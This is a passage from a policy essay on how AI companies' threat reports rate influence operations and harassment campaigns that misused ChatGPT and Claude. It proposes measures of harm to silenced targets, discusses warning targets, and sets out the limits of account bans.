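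The other example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. A false front is an organisation or person that looks independent but secretly works for someone else. Russian operators appeared to use an invented woman named Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a research platform in Latin America. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora, and that its local employees seemed to do their research in good faith.

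The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also meddled in local politics. They claimed to have used a fake email address to tell schools in Lima, Peru, to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia. In it, a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied.

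OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its highest rating so far. Newspaper coverage alone would have put it in Category 4, and the involvement of a prominent politician fits Category 5. The operation would belong in Category 6 if Bolivia's denial counted as a policy response, but the denial did not change any policy, so OpenAI's choice is reasonable.

The rating still can't show whether anyone in Peru or Bolivia came to think worse of Ukraine. The operators' own reports don't help much because, as Bot Mutiny notes, the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

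The same difficulty affects the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside it. Operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4, though they often drew few comments or reactions. It put the operators' batches of social media comments in Category 2. A high category means that material reached a place where many people could see it, but it doesn't measure how many people saw it.

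### Threats that need no audience

Suppose someone sends a journalist a private message naming her daughter's school, and she closes her account that evening. The attack succeeded completely, but only she saw the message. Investigators using the Breakout Scale would put the attack in Category 1, the lowest, if they could rate it at all.

If the journalist had published the message instead, newspapers might have covered it, raising the rating to Category 4. Scott Shambaugh's reply to the AI agent did draw press coverage, so the scale would rate a failed attempt to silence him higher than a successful attempt that nobody heard about.

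The scale covers some intimidation. Any call for violence puts an operation in Category 6, however small its audience. If false complaints led a platform to suspend a critic, an investigator might also count the suspension as a concrete action. But the scale can miss harassment that silences people without any official decision, as well as threats that don't call for violence.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap when describing an operation that used an X account called Focus Lens News. It rated the public part of the operation at the low end of Category 2, but said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of the operators' social engineering (tricking people into giving them information or access) and other covert work. Stating this limit was more honest than applying the low rating to the whole operation.

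*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticizes the scale more broadly for suiting campaigns that try to go viral better than those that don't need wide exposure. The paper cites Anthropic's own call in April 2025 for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and join communities. The paper's proposed framework covers conversations between individuals and AI, integration into communities, and information built into models. It would be better than counting shares for assessing operations that use fake friends. A company that wants to detect silencing also needs to find out whether the person stopped speaking.

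### One operation, two kinds of harm

Anthropic reports influence operations and surveillance as separate areas of harm and rates only influence operations on the Breakout Scale, but some operators do both. It reported the Uyghur case under surveillance, so the planned attacks on journalists abroad have no rating, though a plan that nobody has carried out would be hard to rate anyway.

Anthropic reported an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, under influence operations. It put the operation in Category 2 because it spread its material through the group's own media and supporting accounts. But the operators had also copied a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts, imitate his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved.

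The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They built psychological profiles of dozens of people from an archive of 51,944 messages. They seem to have been aiming to recruit people, and Anthropic reports no sign that they wanted to frighten anyone. But Iranian security officers who obtained those files could use them to arrest people, and contacts who discovered the deception might stop discussing politics online. Both could happen even if few people saw the MEK's videos.

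The rating of the Central African operation leaves out a similar danger. The operation was rated Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The same operator also tracked opposition politicians and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, which Claude refused to do.

OpenAI listed the Chinese police unit's "cyber special operations" as a covert influence operation, although much of the unit's work was harassment. Whichever category a company chooses, it could also briefly describe whom the operators targeted and what happened to those people.

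### Measuring harm to targets

Five measures would cover most of what the earlier cases showed about silencing. No company has all the data they require, and each measure could produce misleading results for different reasons.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets and how vulnerable they are | The AI company sees names and plans, and human-rights groups may know who has family within the attacker's reach | Operators exaggerate, and some people on a list may never hear from them |
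| Restrictions on targets' accounts | The social media platform | The target may have broken a rule, or software may have acted without any complaint |
| Changes in targets' posting | The platform, or researchers if the posts are public | People stop posting for other reasons, move elsewhere, or post as often about safer subjects |
| Contact with relatives | The relatives, the target and whoever made contact | Families may hide a visit to protect the target, and some visits may have another cause |
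| Reports from the targets | The targets and organisations they trust | The most frightened may not answer, and others may be wrong about why they went quiet |

Companies could start with the number of targets, because they already publish it in some cases. Anthropic reported that one operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates had researched and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. But a simple count ignores how vulnerable the targets are, which matters at least as much. A European politician has staff and police protection, while an exile whose parents live in Xinjiang may have neither and much more to lose.

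Platforms could report how many account restrictions they reversed on appeal after learning about an operation. A reversal is better evidence of a false complaint than a restriction is. But this count would miss people who never appealed, perhaps because they had already given up.

Measuring changes in posting requires AI companies and platforms to cooperate. An AI company could give a platform the names of the accounts that an operation attacked. The platform could compare how posting changed on those accounts and on similar ones that were not attacked, then publish only the average difference so that no list of frightened critics becomes public. Both companies would still have to protect the list, since another government might want it.

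A platform could reliably detect only large effects from a small operation. Suppose an operation attacks 39 people, the number of opposition accounts that one Iranian unit chose to monitor, and the platform compares each target with one similar account. If 10% of the similar accounts stop posting anyway, about 37% of the targets would have to stop for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Researchers could detect smaller effects by combining several operations, but they should leave out people who didn't know they were under surveillance.

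Platforms have no records of most visits to relatives, so investigators would have to ask the people involved. Human-rights groups are better placed to do this than an AI company that the target has never dealt with. They could ask when the visit happened, what the visitor wanted, and whether the target then deleted or softened anything. If several families say they received the same demand soon after a relative's post, coincidence becomes less likely.

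Combining the five measures into one score from 1 to 6 would be a mistake. Someone would have to decide how many suspended accounts equal one threat to a parent, and readers wouldn't see that decision in the score. If an operation had a low Breakout rating, only eight targets, and three families reporting visits from the police, readers could understand those facts without a formula.

### Telling the targets

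A company that finds a person's name in an operator's plans could also warn her. She might secure her accounts, tell her relatives what to expect and keep evidence. She could also tell the company whether the attack reached her, which would fill one of the largest gaps in threat reports. Apple and Google already warn customers when they believe government hackers have targeted them.

Warning a target is harder for an AI company because the target may not be its customer. The company may know her only as a name in someone else's conversation, so it could easily contact the wrong person. In the Chinese case, operators had created accounts that imitated real dissidents, so a warning meant for a dissident might reach the operators instead. Operators could also send fake warnings to frighten people. Working through a human-rights organisation that already knows the target would reduce these risks.

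A genuine warning can also silence people, as Li Ying's warning to his followers seems to have done. Under the rule from the first section, suppose the benefit of speaking is 10 and the harm of an attack is 100. A warning that raises a woman's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to 15% raises her expected harm from 5 to 15, so she stops speaking. If the warning comes with practical help that lowers the harm of an attack to 60, her expected harm is 9, and she keeps speaking.

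Companies should pair warnings with specific help and avoid vague alarms. If someone targeted by an influence operation is in serious danger, or her family is, the company should probably tell her even if the warning makes her quieter, because she can't make a sensible choice about a risk she doesn't know about. Sometimes silence will be the right choice for her. The company should then count that silence as part of the harm the operation did, and not blame the warning alone.

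### What a ban can't reach

A ban stops the banned accounts from using one company's models, but the operators may come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how a Russia-based operation returned a year after the company had exposed it. Its operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Sharing indicators makes such moves harder, but it is less clear whether it reduces the harm. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies propaganda, concludes that evidence is limited for most measures against foreign information manipulation, apart from fact-checking and media literacy.

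A ban also cannot stop operators from using models they run on their own computers, such as those in Mali's surveillance platform. A threat report can therefore cover only operators who used a commercial model and were caught. A fall in the number of exposed operations could mean that misuse had declined or that more operators had switched to running models themselves.

Bans also do little when operators use AI only for office work. The Dark Clark operators mostly had ChatGPT write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. They could have written the reports themselves. The ban may have hurt the Iranian operators more, because they had relied on ChatGPT to polish their English. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped them write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

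Operators often expose their campaigns by using AI for office work. The Dark Clark operators discussed wages, hiring and firing with ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran the Social Research Center and did not just work for it. The case provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

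Banning such an account stops investigators from watching the operation but does little to hinder the operators. Waiting could reveal more names and tactics, and perhaps whether a target had stopped speaking out. But the company would be helping the operators in the meantime, and their targets would be harassed for longer.
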